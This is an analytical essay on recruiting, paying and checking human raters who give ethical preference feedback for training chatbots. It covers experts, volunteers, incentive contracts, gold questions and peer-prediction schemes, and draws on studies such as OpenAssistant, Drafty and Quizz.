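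A developer that hires ethicists should therefore take the same precautions as with other raters. It should randomise the order of prompts and answers, and repeat some questions in different words. The experiments give it little reason to give an ethicist's verdict more weight than anyone else's. Ethicists could be more useful in looking for contradictions in the guidelines or explaining why an answer's argument fails, since these tasks use the skills that Singer describes.

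### Should users defer to an ethicist's verdict?

Even if ethicists were reliable, a user might have reason not to take their word. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys explanations of why trusting someone else's moral judgement seems odd. One is that people should try to understand for themselves why an action is right. A user who learns that they should take a job abroad, but not why, may not know what to do if their father falls ill. Another is that deferring to others damages a person's moral character.

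Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem it is to rely on other people's word on moral questions. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on reliable moral testimony may be less than ideal, but argues that it has not been shown to be bad. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) rejects the four main explanations of the problem but still defends a moderate version of the worry. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can help people understand a moral question if the speaker doesn't simply expect them to defer.

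In ordinary preference training, the reward model learns which answer an ethicist chose but not why. Ethicists could partly make up for this by preferring answers that give users reasons they can examine. This would help with any raters, because a crowdworker's unexplained choice is no easier to learn from than an ethicist's.

### What expert ratings cost

At the $400 an hour that some recruiters offer civil rights attorneys, one hour of expert time costs as much as 16 to 33 hours of simple rating. Disagreement makes experts more expensive still, because a developer needs several of them per answer to get a stable average. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average of n ratings is:

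n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Jafari and colleagues report an overall reliability of 0.27. At that level, each answer would need ratings from five psychiatrists for the average to reach a reliability of 0.60, which researchers usually call good. The factor on acknowledging limits would need 16. Adding raters would make the average more stable but not more correct.

Experts also tend to come from a narrow group. All three of Jafari's psychiatrists trained in the United States. OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. This adds more cultures and more than one profession, but they are all still clinicians. If clinicians share a blind spot, adding more of them won't remove it. For example, they may see advice to consult a professional as the safe choice, while a user who can't afford one may feel turned away.

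Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers, peer supporters and community health workers have their own knowledge of what helps. Some of them might rate answers for less than a specialist's fee. But the researchers expect including them to increase disagreement, so the developer would have to decide how to use that disagreement.

### Can experts judge the facts and others the values?

A developer could save experts' time by asking them only about facts and consequences and leaving questions of value to other raters. Bertrand Russell made a similar distinction. According to Singer, Russell thought science could show whether a practice achieves a given end, but that arguing for the end itself was closer to preaching.

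This division works well for the antidepressant question. A doctor can reject any answer that tells the user to stop the drug overnight, and other raters can compare the remaining answers on honesty and privacy. Experts may not have to read every answer. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for answers to users with psychosis. Raters who weren't experts in the field then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. This suggests the criteria were clear, though clinicians might still have rated the answers differently.

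Expert rating works less well when a user mentions suicidal thoughts and asks the chatbot to stop suggesting helplines. An expert has to estimate whether another suggestion would drive the user away, and whether leaving it out would mean missing an emergency. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Because these predictions are so unreliable, an expert who rates the answer is also making a value judgement about which mistake would be worse.

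Some standards that seem purely professional also involve value judgments. Experts A and C disagreed about what a chatbot should have to say about itself, which depends partly on what role they think AI should have in mental health care. In Chi and colleagues' study, training helped raters notice when an answer took the user's side. Whether the answer should have taken the user's side depends on whether the other person treated the user unfairly, and that person isn't there to give their account.

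Even when experts describe only consequences, their choice of words can influence the people who judge values. If changing "saved" to "die" can reverse the majority view among philosophers, the wording of a doctor's summary could also reverse the majority view on a panel of the public. The developer could reduce this risk by having a second expert write another summary, or by showing the panel the same figures both as people saved and as people who die.

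Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, then measuring their agreement on each factor before deciding how to combine their ratings. A developer could then let experts veto an answer on points where nearly all of them agree, such as whether to stop an antidepressant overnight. For the user who doesn't want to hear about helplines, the developer could give the people judging values both A's and B's reasons instead of an average of their scores.

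## Would unpaid or mission-driven people give better ethical feedback?

A developer that can't afford experts at $400 an hour might look for people who would rate answers for free because they care what chatbots tell people. A woman who has spent 20 years helping bereaved families at her synagogue, for example, would see at once which answer about flowers for a Jewish colleague was wrong. She has no reason to rush, because she gains nothing by finishing early, and she can stop when she is tired. She can also say what she thinks, because nobody can cut her pay for disagreeing with the developer.

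Intrinsic motivation is psychologists' term for doing a task for its interest or purpose rather than for payment. It doesn't guarantee knowledge, care or honesty, though the case for volunteers assumes that it does. A volunteer can be careful but badly informed, or can use their knowledge to push the model toward a cause. People who believe in the work may also need to be paid for it.

### From EthicsNet to OpenAssistant

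In 2018 a project called EthicsNet offered $10,000 in prizes for ideas on how to build a public dataset of kind behaviour for machines to learn from. The project was inspired by ImageNet, a dataset that had helped machine vision advance quickly. In *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, Watson asked people to act as guardians of AI and teach it as parents teach their children. EthicsNet wanted the public to supply enough basic moral intuitions for a machine to behave like "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog".

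The project also aimed for a fast, simple process so that more people could take part. Such a process suits the question about flowers, which someone who knows the custom can answer in seconds, but it suits the job-abroad question much less. It also conflicts with the hope that volunteers will take their time. The contest was only for designs, so it gives no evidence about how good the feedback would have been.

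STREAM, a website built by researchers in Beijing, collected 12,498 moral judgements from 51 people, an average of 245 each (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *STREAM*). Volunteers read about a situation and an action, such as a man stealing medicine he can't afford for his dying wife. They call the action moral, immoral, ambiguous or unrelated to morality, then record how strongly they hold that view and how certain they are. One volunteer called the theft moral but wasn't very certain, while another called it immoral and was very certain. An ordinary preference pair wouldn't record how certain each of them was.

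STREAM asks volunteers for their age, gender, country, education and religion because its developers want to show how moral judgements differ between groups. They criticise earlier datasets for using annotators from few cultures, but 51 people can't represent many cultures either. Their comparison of people with language models included only people in China aged 18 to 44 with at least a bachelor's degree. They also reduced about nine judgements per scenario to a single verdict by voting, which removed the disagreement the site had recorded. STREAM ranks its users by how many judgements they make, which gives even volunteers a reason to hurry.

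OpenAssistant was far larger, with more than 13,500 volunteers producing most of its 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). The organisers wanted to give researchers outside the big companies a public source of human feedback. Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, labelled messages for problems such as hate speech, and ranked alternative answers to the same prompt.

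Several people ranked each set of answers, and the project combined their rankings with a version of a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose nine volunteers rank three answers to the job-abroad question: go, stay, and wait a year. Four rank them go, stay, wait. Three rank them stay, wait, go, and two rank them wait, go, stay. Seven of the nine prefer "stay" to "wait", six prefer "go" to "stay", and five prefer "wait" to "go". No order satisfies all three majorities. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest and drops any that contradicts those already accepted, so the final order is go, stay, wait. The reward model learns to score "go" above "wait", although five of the nine volunteers preferred "wait".

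However, the project didn't ask for volunteers' moral convictions. The guidelines in the appendix to *OpenAssistant Conversations* required them to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank answers by personal belief. If a prompt asked for an opinion, the volunteer writing the answer had to present at least two common viewpoints and attribute none of them to the assistant. In Coyne's terms, these volunteers were an extension of the organisers. OpenAssistant is good evidence that thousands of people will do this work unpaid, but not that they would give better ethical judgements than hired raters.

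The models trained on the data don't settle that either. Reinforcement learning improved them on some tests and not on others. Köpf and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because their volunteers had ranked answers written by people, while OpenAI's raters had ranked answers written by the model in training.

### Who joined OpenAssistant?

The organisers announced a survey on the project's chat server, and 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Over 95% were glad they had contributed. Active volunteers were more likely to see and answer the survey, so less active ones may have been different. But the active volunteers also had the most influence on the data, because a small number of people contributed a large share of it. Köpf and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents those people's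 values, and recommend using their models only for academic research.

Publicity affected who volunteered. English dominated because the project began among English-speaking programmers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had promoted the project. Volunteers also preferred some tasks to others. They wrote so many opening prompts that the organisers had to draw lots to decide which to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got past the first message. A company can assign the less popular tasks to hired workers.

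*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless recommends crowdsourcing and citizen science to make collecting this kind of data more democratic. It warns that replacing people with AI judges moves decisions from contributors to the judge and whoever writes its prompt. OpenAssistant was democratic in that anyone could join, but it was a much worse sample of the public than a paid poll.

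### How do volunteers compare with hired workers?

*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) compared paid and unpaid contributors to Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. Over six weeks in 2023, the site had 2,723 unpaid visitors. The researchers also hired 115 people through Prolific, at $8, $12 or $16 an hour, to add missing professors. They checked 341 of the visitors' edits and 340 of the hired workers' edits by hand, and found that 96% of the visitors' edits were accurate, compared with 76% of the hired workers'.

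| Fact about a professor | Unpaid visitors | Hired workers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Name | 98% | 94% |
| Where they got their doctorate | 98% | 79% |
| Where they got their first degree | 87% | 78% |
| Research field | 96% | 63% |
| Year they joined the university | 94% | 50% |

Visitors were 1.9 times as accurate on the year a professor joined, which is hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate on the research field, which takes some knowledge of computer science. But the first degree is also hard to find, and the gap there was small enough to be due to chance, so the visitors' advantage on hard-to-find facts comes largely from the joining year.

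The two groups also did different jobs. A hired worker had to fill in a whole row about a stranger, while a visitor could correct a single cell, perhaps about their own supervisor. Visitors who answered a survey rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 for the hired workers. Higher pay didn't close the gap in accuracy. Workers paid $8 an hour were 79% accurate and those paid $16 were 73% accurate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

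An earlier study, *Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014), used Google advertisements to find unpaid people who already knew a subject, such as the symptoms of diseases, and would take a quiz on it. Some questions had known answers, which measured each person's competence, and others collected new information. For comparison, the researchers also hired people on two platforms, paying them by the question or by the hour, with a bonus for good scores.

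Most of the hired workers did little better than guessing, and the best was 68% accurate over 40 answers. The unpaid users did better overall, largely because those who knew little soon left, while hired workers who knew little kept going for the money. Unpaid users also typically answered within 10 seconds, compared with about a minute for hired workers, so a developer that treated quick answers as careless would have excluded the better group.

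Volunteers had no such lead on Planet Hunters, a project in which people search graphs of a star's brightness for the dips that a passing planet causes. For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave 356 Mechanical Turk workers graphs with simulated dips, so that the right answers were known. They then compared the workers' marks with those volunteers had made on the same graphs.

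The volunteers found 52% of the dips, and 66% of their marks were correct. Workers paid per minute found 50%, and 71% of their marks were correct. Those paid per graph worked faster and found only 45%. Volunteers held up better on the hardest graphs, but they had used a different interface and tutorial, so we can conclude little from small gaps.

Mao and colleagues also asked the hired workers why they stopped. Many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared that the researchers would reject it and damage their record on the platform, but others didn't want to supply bad data. So people who rate for money may still care about the result.

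Across the three studies, unpaid people did much better than hired workers on tasks that needed knowledge the workers lacked, and about as well when a short tutorial taught everyone what to look for. Differences in knowledge explain this pattern at least as well as differences in pay.

### Is it the lack of pay, or the people who volunteer?

None of these studies randomly assigned people to be paid or unpaid. The volunteers chose to take part, so they differed from the hired workers before the work began.

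Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich compared two groups of unpaid users, so pay can't explain the differences between them. They recruited the groups for the same quiz through two advertising campaigns with equal budgets. One campaign targeted people interested in the topic, and its software used feedback to identify which websites sent the most useful visitors. The other used general keywords and had no such feedback. The targeted campaign produced 2,866 answers and the other 279. By the researchers' measure, each answer from the targeted campaign also contained about 20% more information.

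A developer could measure the effect of pay itself by recruiting people who agree to rate for nothing, then surprising a random half with a payment. It could also hire a third group in the usual way for the same pay. Suppose the unpaid volunteers scored 96% on questions with known answers, the paid volunteers 94%, and the hired group 76%. Payment would then account for 2 points of the 20-point gap between the unpaid volunteers and the hired group, and differences between the people would account for the other 18. Comparing the two paid groups would show how an advertised wage changes who applies, which the surprise payment alone can't show.

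Paying volunteers might well make them less careful, because money can displace their own reasons for doing the work. This effect is called motivation crowding. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich explain that a payment shows people exactly how much the requester values their work, so a low payment can be worse than none. They cite "Pay enough or don't pay at all" by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini.

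Pay didn't seem to deter volunteers on Drafty. Wallace and colleagues asked 121 visitors and hired workers to choose between imaginary tasks that differed in pay, length, purpose and other features. Higher pay made a task more attractive to both groups, though $16 an hour attracted visitors only about half as strongly as hired workers. Visitors who had made only accurate edits were especially drawn to tasks that might pay for exceptional work. These survey choices don't show how carefully people would work if they were paid.

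Purpose can also matter to paid workers. Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) offered crowdworkers tasks from either a for-profit or a non-profit organisation. According to Wallace and colleagues, people preferred the non-profit, and the chance to help others could attract them even at lower pay. Mao and colleagues note that higher pay didn't improve the quality of the work. On Drafty, the hired workers who made no mistakes cared more than the others about whether a task was interesting, ethical or useful to someone. Caring about a task might make people do it better. Or people who know a subject might enjoy working on it, in which case a developer should select for knowledge.

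### Why the results may not apply to ethical questions

People who used Drafty to look for a supervisor needed accurate data, so their interests matched the researchers'. But on an ethical question, people who care about the answer often want a particular side to win. A volunteer who rates answers about eating meat may read every word and still choose the answer against meat every time. The developer would then get careful, consistent ratings that reflect only one side of the argument.

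Self-selection would also work differently for ethical questions. In Quizz, people were more likely to leave after getting questions wrong, which removed those who knew little from a quiz about symptoms. People also contributed more when the site showed them the correct answers. Nobody can show a volunteer the correct answer to the job-abroad question. A project could show what most other people chose, but then volunteers who disagreed with the majority might feel out of place and leave.

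OpenAssistant's reward system could have had a similar effect. Volunteers earned points and a place on public leaderboards, and many of the points for an answer depended on how other volunteers ranked it. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the people whose contributions had received the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. It helped a few moderators catch vandals among thousands of users. But if volunteers down-voted an answer because they disliked its moral outlook, its author would also move up the list.

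Some of the volunteers' advantage should still apply to ethical questions. Knowing what mourners find comforting is much like knowing a professor's research field, and people who care about a question may be more willing to read two long answers to the end. A developer could test for this by adding items on which nearly everyone who understands the custom or argument agrees. A high score would show that a volunteer is informed and attentive, but not that their view on a disputed question deserves more weight than anyone else's.

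Some chatbot users already rate answers for free. They know their own circumstances and want good help, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may give a higher rating to an answer that takes their side.

### Free work for profitable companies

The most obvious objection to volunteer rating is that it gives rich companies free labour. Clients of Mercor and its competitors pay for knowledge of medicine, law and software. If they expected people to provide moral judgement for free, they would be treating it as less valuable than that knowledge.

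Defenders of volunteer rating can reply that people freely give their time to Wikipedia, and that a public dataset benefits everyone. That includes companies, so volunteers may help train a model for a company they would refuse to work for. OpenAssistant released its data under a permissive licence, and the EthicsNet contest required finalists to allow commercial use of their work.

Using volunteers also saves a company little money. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks. If each task took five minutes, paying everyone $12 an hour would have cost $625,000, less than a sixth of what Mercor was paying its experts every day by August 2026. A charity might not be able to raise that much, but a large developer could, so it would need a better reason than cost for not paying raters.

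Companies might struggle to attract volunteers in any case. In the choice experiment on Drafty, every group disliked requests from for-profit companies and preferred to hear from a friend, a relative or a public site such as Wikipedia.

### Who can afford to volunteer?

Rating takes time that many people need to spend earning money. Among the hired workers on Drafty who answered the survey, half of those paid $16 an hour used the income for at least some of their bills, compared with about a quarter of those paid $12 and 18% of those paid $8. If the work were unpaid, people who need the income would be the first to leave. Raters who have never lived on benefits might then be the only ones judging whether to report a friend's benefit fraud.

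Hired pools can also be narrow, as OpenAI's was in 2022. But a developer that pays can set quotas and raise its offer until it fills them. With volunteers, it has to persuade people to take part or adjust the results afterwards.

Adjusting for a pool as lopsided as OpenAssistant's makes the results much less precise. Suppose 89.1% of the volunteers are men and the rest are women. To give each sex half the influence, the developer has to count each woman's ratings about 4.6 times and each man's 0.56 times. Because so much then depends on a few women, 1,000 equally active volunteers give an estimate only about as precise as one from 390 people in a balanced pool. The adjustment is also valid only if the women who joined think like the women who didn't, which is doubtful for a project that recruited among programmers.

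Advertising could help a developer find suitable unpaid raters. In Quizz, Google's software found knowledgeable people on health websites such as that of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. A developer could look for carers or recent emigrants in the same way, but would still have to pay for the advertisements. Quizz spent an average of 16 cents on advertising for each fact it established with 99% accuracy. Of the 11,825 people who clicked on its advertisements in one month, only 4,091 answered even one question.

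OpenAssistant split conversations into single tasks, so it lost little when a volunteer dropped out. That works less well for ethical questions, where raters may need practice and discussion. Volunteers may also leave when the material is unpleasant, which is good for them but leaves gaps in the data. OpenAssistant told its volunteers not to write prompts that the assistant could only refuse, so its dataset has few of the harmful requests that safety teams most need to cover.

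### What if the volunteers have an agenda?

People with strong views have the most reason to volunteer. Suppose the public is evenly split between two answers, and campaigners who always choose answer 1 supply 20% of the ratings. The pooled preference for answer 1 rises from 50% to 60%, and the score gap rises from 0 to 0.41. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, training then multiplies the odds of answer 1 by about 58. If the campaigners supplied 1% of the ratings, training would multiply the odds by about 1.2.

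A few dozen campaigners could supply 20% of the ratings on one topic. If a dataset contains 500 pairs of answers about eating meat and each pair gets three ratings, 30 campaigners who can choose their own tasks need to rate only ten pairs each. A project can make this much harder by assigning tasks at random and capping how many ratings one person contributes. Neither measure helps if campaigners join in large numbers, and a cap also limits honest enthusiasts.

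Ratings from people with a cause can still be useful. The Moral Circle Alignment Lab prepares training data on animal welfare and the possible sentience of non-human beings, and says it aims to make the ethical views in AI training data more diverse. Animals can't rate answers, so a developer that wants to consider their interests needs people to speak for them. The developer could treat such a dataset as evidence from advocates, keep it separate from surveys of the public, and decide openly how much weight to give it. If the same advocates joined an ordinary rater pool, nobody could distinguish their influence from public opinion.

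Campaigners could also try to influence the raters companies already hire. Some people who worry about AI safety favour advertising on the forums where raters gather, with links to short guides on how raters' choices affect a model. Such guides might help raters notice dangerous answers, but organisers would find it very hard to check whether anyone's ratings had changed, and raters or their employers might see the campaign as ideological interference. A successful campaign would also make raters worse at their job if that job is to apply the developer's policy, or bias the sample if they were hired to represent public opinion.

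A volunteer has more independence from the developer than a hired rater does, but may owe more to a movement.

### Options between a wage and nothing

A developer can recruit people for their knowledge and commitment and still pay them. Covering expenses such as childcare and internet access would help some people take part, though not those who would lose a day's wages. A flat honorarium for a block of work, say $200 for ten hours, would make up for at least some lost earnings. It also removes the incentive to rush, although some people may still do the minimum. The Planet Hunters results are encouraging because workers paid by the minute were about as accurate overall as volunteers. Honoraria for 500 people would cost $100,000, a fifth of what Lambert describes as a small data contract.

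Keeping pay low to attract only people who believe in the work would screen out poorer people without a clear gain in quality. On Drafty, hired workers paid $8 an hour cared more about helping strangers than those paid $16. They may have been more altruistic to begin with, since people chose which tasks to accept. But the $8 workers weren't significantly more accurate, and fewer of them relied on the money.

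Courts deal with self-selection by choosing jurors at random and paying them a fixed amount whatever their verdict. A developer could do both. Random invitations would bring in people who would never volunteer to rate chatbots, and a fixed payment would leave them free to disagree. Unlike a court, a company can't compel anyone to serve. If only one in 20 accepts, the panel may still be mostly enthusiasts, so the developer should pay enough to persuade people with no particular interest in AI.

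The developer could also give the money to a non-profit that recruits and pays the raters. In the choice experiment, people disliked requests from non-profits less than requests from companies, but a non-profit's name alone did little to motivate them. The stronger argument for using a non-profit is that a separate organisation could protect raters who disagree with the developer. To do that, it would need a contract that fixes its funding in advance and lets it publish the ratings.

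## How do pay schemes and quality checks change what raters report?

A flat fee leaves raters free to disagree, but it pays someone who clicks at random as much as someone who reads both answers twice. The company sees only the choice, so on the job-abroad question it can't tell whether a vote for staying was a considered view or a random click. It can't tell from the finished model either, because training mixes each person's ratings with thousands of others. Economists call it moral hazard when one side decides how much effort to make and the other pays without seeing it.

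### What carelessness does to the score gap

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat carelessness as coin flipping. For each pair of answers, a rater judges with care with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If careful raters would choose answer 1 with probability p, the recorded probability is:

η × p + (1 − η) × 0.5

In the pool with 70% of raters from group A, careful raters favor taking the job with probability 0.69. If 40% of the ratings are coin flips, that probability falls to 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.614, and the score gap falls from +0.80 to +0.46. The company then needs about three times as many ratings to be equally sure which answer the pool prefers. But the model still learns to prefer the same answer, and much of the damage is hard to see after the last training step. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, that step still multiplies the odds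 of the preferred answer by about 100, compared with 3,000 when all raters are careful.

Random carelessness therefore weakens what the model learns without reversing it, as long as both groups are equally careless. In a pool split evenly between A and B, careful raters choose the job with probability 0.55. If raters from A flip a coin for 40% of their ratings while raters from B stay careful, A's probability of choosing the job drops from 0.90 to 0.74 and the pool's drops to 0.47, so the model learns to recommend staying. Carelessness also isn't always random. A rater who always picks the longer answer teaches the model to write long answers.

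### Checking raters against an expert or against themselves

A company can ask an expert to rate some of the same pairs and count how often the rater and expert agree. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance of a match is (1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5) and q is the probability that the expert chooses answer 1. When people are divided, c is small and a match is weak evidence of effort.

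If the expert comes from the same pool as the raters, c for the job-abroad question is 0.14. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 57% of the time, and one who flips a coin for 40% of the ratings agrees 54% of the time. If every question were this divisive, the company would need about 4,000 checks per rater to tell the two apart reliably. A careful rater from group B would agree with an expert from group A only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who flipped a coin for every rating.

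Most real datasets are less divisive. Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks four of them would need, using reward models' predictions in place of true preferences. Three would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. That is a large share of the work for someone who produces 1,000 ratings a week. A company that could afford so much expert time might as well hire the experts as raters, though it would then need a way to check their ratings too.

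The researchers propose showing each rater some pairs twice. Their simulations assume that careful raters repeat their choice 99% of the time. On that assumption, a rater who flips a coin for 40% of the ratings repeats their choice 79% of the time, and 20 repeated pairs are enough for a useful test. If the company requires at least 19 matches, about 98% of careful raters pass, compared with 6% of these coin-flippers.

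Checking raters against an expert works better than repeating pairs of answers only when the rater and the expert both find most pairs clear-cut and agree on them. That may be true of questions about drug doses, but it is unlikely for questions about duties to parents. Repeating pairs is also fairer to dissenters, because it compares their answers only with their own earlier ones.

Asking raters to judge the same pair of answers twice can miss careless raters and flag careful ones. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent without reading either one. Swapping the answers the second time catches people who always click on the left, but not this rater. Others may remember what they chose before, and careful raters may change their answer because they have no settled preference.

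### Paying a bonus for passing a check

A company can tie a bonus to either check. Under a binary contract, raters receive a base fee plus a fixed bonus if they pass, for example by matching on 19 of 20 repeated pairs. Under a linear contract, every match adds the same amount to their pay.

Liu and colleagues compare both contracts with an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. More checks bring both closer to this ideal, but the linear contract approaches it much faster. With n checks, the linear contract's shortfall is proportional to 1/n and the binary contract's to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 10,000 therefore cuts the linear contract's shortfall about 100-fold and the binary contract's about 14-fold. No other form of contract can approach the ideal faster than the linear one.

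The difference comes from luck. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. Under a binary contract, raters who are sure to pass gain nothing from more care, so they ease off until they are only just above the threshold, where luck still affects whether they get the bonus. Under a linear contract, good and bad luck average out over many pairs. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a linear contract would match the ideal with any number of checks.

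These results assume that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would also earn the full bonus for consistency, and others might copy the trick if they noticed it. A company that pays for consistency therefore also needs a check that raters can pass only by reading the answers.

### Gold questions

Gold questions can serve this purpose. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same team, argues that a gold question must have a clear correct answer and look like the rest of the work. A wrong choice doesn't show carelessness if careful people disagree about the answer, and raters who can spot the gold questions will be careful only on those. The paper suggests using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred, because raters can more easily game a small set.

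To find suitable questions, they keep the pairs on which an existing reward model's prediction is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tested, one reward model's predictions matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

They then asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same two questions labeled as attention checks, with instructions on which answer to select. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven pairs.

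| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions seem to identify careful raters better, but with 45 people in each version, the four-point difference between the gaps could be due to chance. The labelled version also included a flawed question. It told people to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, although their task was to pick the safer answer, so a conscientious rater might have refused. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether gold questions make people more careful.

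Gold questions are harder to use for ethics because some ethical questions, such as the job-abroad one, have no certain answer, unlike requests such as how to smuggle weapons. A reward model's confidence can also reflect blind spots its earlier raters shared. It might confidently score a clock as a good present, and a Chinese rater who correctly disagreed would then lose the bonus.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a way to check ordinary users without gold questions. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This may work for programming, but a model that writes better code doesn't necessarily give better advice about ageing parents.

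### Do bonuses improve the work?

The contract results come from theory, but Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested pay schemes by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to them. In the main experiment, 1,000 people proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Each scheme below is compared with a flat payment of 50 cents.

| Task | Pay on top of 50 cents | Effect on quality |
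|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | $1 for finding 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Proofreading | $1 for everyone | 1.3 more typos found |
| Proofreading | $1 for finding every typo others found | No significant effect |
| Comparing pairs of images | $1 for everyone | Significant improvement |
| Comparing pairs of images | $1 for getting 80% right | Largest improvement |
| Copying out handwriting | $1 for 90% accuracy | No significant effect |
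| Transcribing accented speech | $1 for 80%, 85% or 90% accuracy | No significant effect |

A five-cent bonus did little to improve proofreading. Larger bonuses helped more, but with diminishing returns. In the main experiment, paying everyone an extra dollar worked as well as a performance bonus, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

Ho and colleagues think bonuses help only when more effort leads to better work. People who spent longer on proofreading found more typos, but those who spent longer on transcription were no more accurate. Rating an ethical answer probably resembles proofreading in some ways and transcription in others. Extra effort can help a rater notice that an answer ignores the user's question, but it won't give them the knowledge that flowers are a poor gift for a Jewish mourner.

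The proofreading experiment also suggests why a higher flat payment helped. Some workers were guaranteed payment if they found just one typo. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Mechanical Turk lets clients reject work and withhold payment, so workers may treat any payment as conditional on quality, and a larger payment gives them more to lose. On an ethical question, fear of losing the payment could lead them to choose whatever answer they think the client wants.

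Ho and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues that compared fourteen incentive schemes for inexpert raters. The schemes made little difference to quality, perhaps because the bonuses were only three cents on a base of 30. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only the one that penalised workers who disagreed with other workers produced results significantly different from the control group's.

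### When agreement pays better than honesty

Penalising disagreement is dangerous for ethical questions because it can pay raters to guess the common view and report it as their own. Suppose raters earn a bonus whenever they match another rater chosen at random. In the pool where 69% prefer taking the job, a rater who prefers staying earns the bonus 31% of the time by answering honestly and 69% of the time by choosing the job.

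If half of the dissenters do this, the recorded share in favor of taking the job rises from 69% to 84.5%, and the score gap rises from +0.80 to +1.70. Carelessness has the opposite effect on the gap. Conformity also raises the chance that two raters agree from 57% to 74%, so a company that judges quality by inter-rater agreement would conclude that its bonus had improved the data.

Gold questions on contested topics have a similar effect, but raters guess the developer's view rather than the majority's. This is a problem unless the raters' job is to apply the developer's judgement to more answers.

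### Can payment reward honesty without a known answer?

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that score raters against one another without simply rewarding agreement. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed one for preference pairs in *Carrot and Stick*. For example, three raters might compare three answers to the job-abroad question: go, stay, and wait a year. Ana compares "go" with "stay", Ben compares "wait" with "stay", and Chloe compares "wait" with "go". Ana earns a bonus if she and Ben both choose the first answer in their respective pairs or both choose the second. She pays an equal penalty if her choice matches Chloe's in the same way.

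If Ana prefers going to staying, and other people's tastes are somewhat like hers, "wait" is more likely to beat "stay" than to beat "go". That makes Ben more likely than Chloe to choose the first answer in his pair, so Ana does best by reporting her real preference. If all three always choose the first answer without reading, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. Flipping a coin also earns nothing on average.

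The scheme thus discourages laziness, but it doesn't protect people who know they are in a minority. Suppose Ana prefers staying, but knows that 70% of people would choose "wait" over "stay" and only 40% would choose it over "go". If she reports "stay", she matches Ben 30% of the time and Chloe 60% of the time, so she loses money on average. If she reports "go", she gains money on average. Chen and colleagues' proof that honesty pays assumes that raters' own preferences are their best clue to everyone else's, but someone from a small religious community usually has better clues.

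A variant for social networks rewards people for agreeing more with their friends than with strangers. This would suit minorities better, though it could still reward them for reporting the view expected of their circle.

Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is less likely to penalize minority answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it as a way to get honest ratings for RLHF. Raters give their own answer and predict how many people will choose each one, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn more. If raters predict that 20% will choose staying and 31% do, staying earns more than going, even though it is the minority view. But raters have to do extra work, and the proof that honesty pays depends on strong assumptions about how they form their predictions.

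Even when honesty pays best on average, it may not be a rater's best choice. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees that honesty is best hold only if raters value every extra point equally. A rater who gets a bonus only above a certain score may prefer a riskier strategy. The paper presents a scheme for two-option questions in which honesty gives raters the best chance of reaching any score, so it is also the best choice when a bonus depends on reaching a set score.

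Experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 study in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would earn. They soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better. People who had no financial reason to be honest told the truth more often. But telling the truth took no effort in this game, so the result may not apply to raters who have to read long answers.

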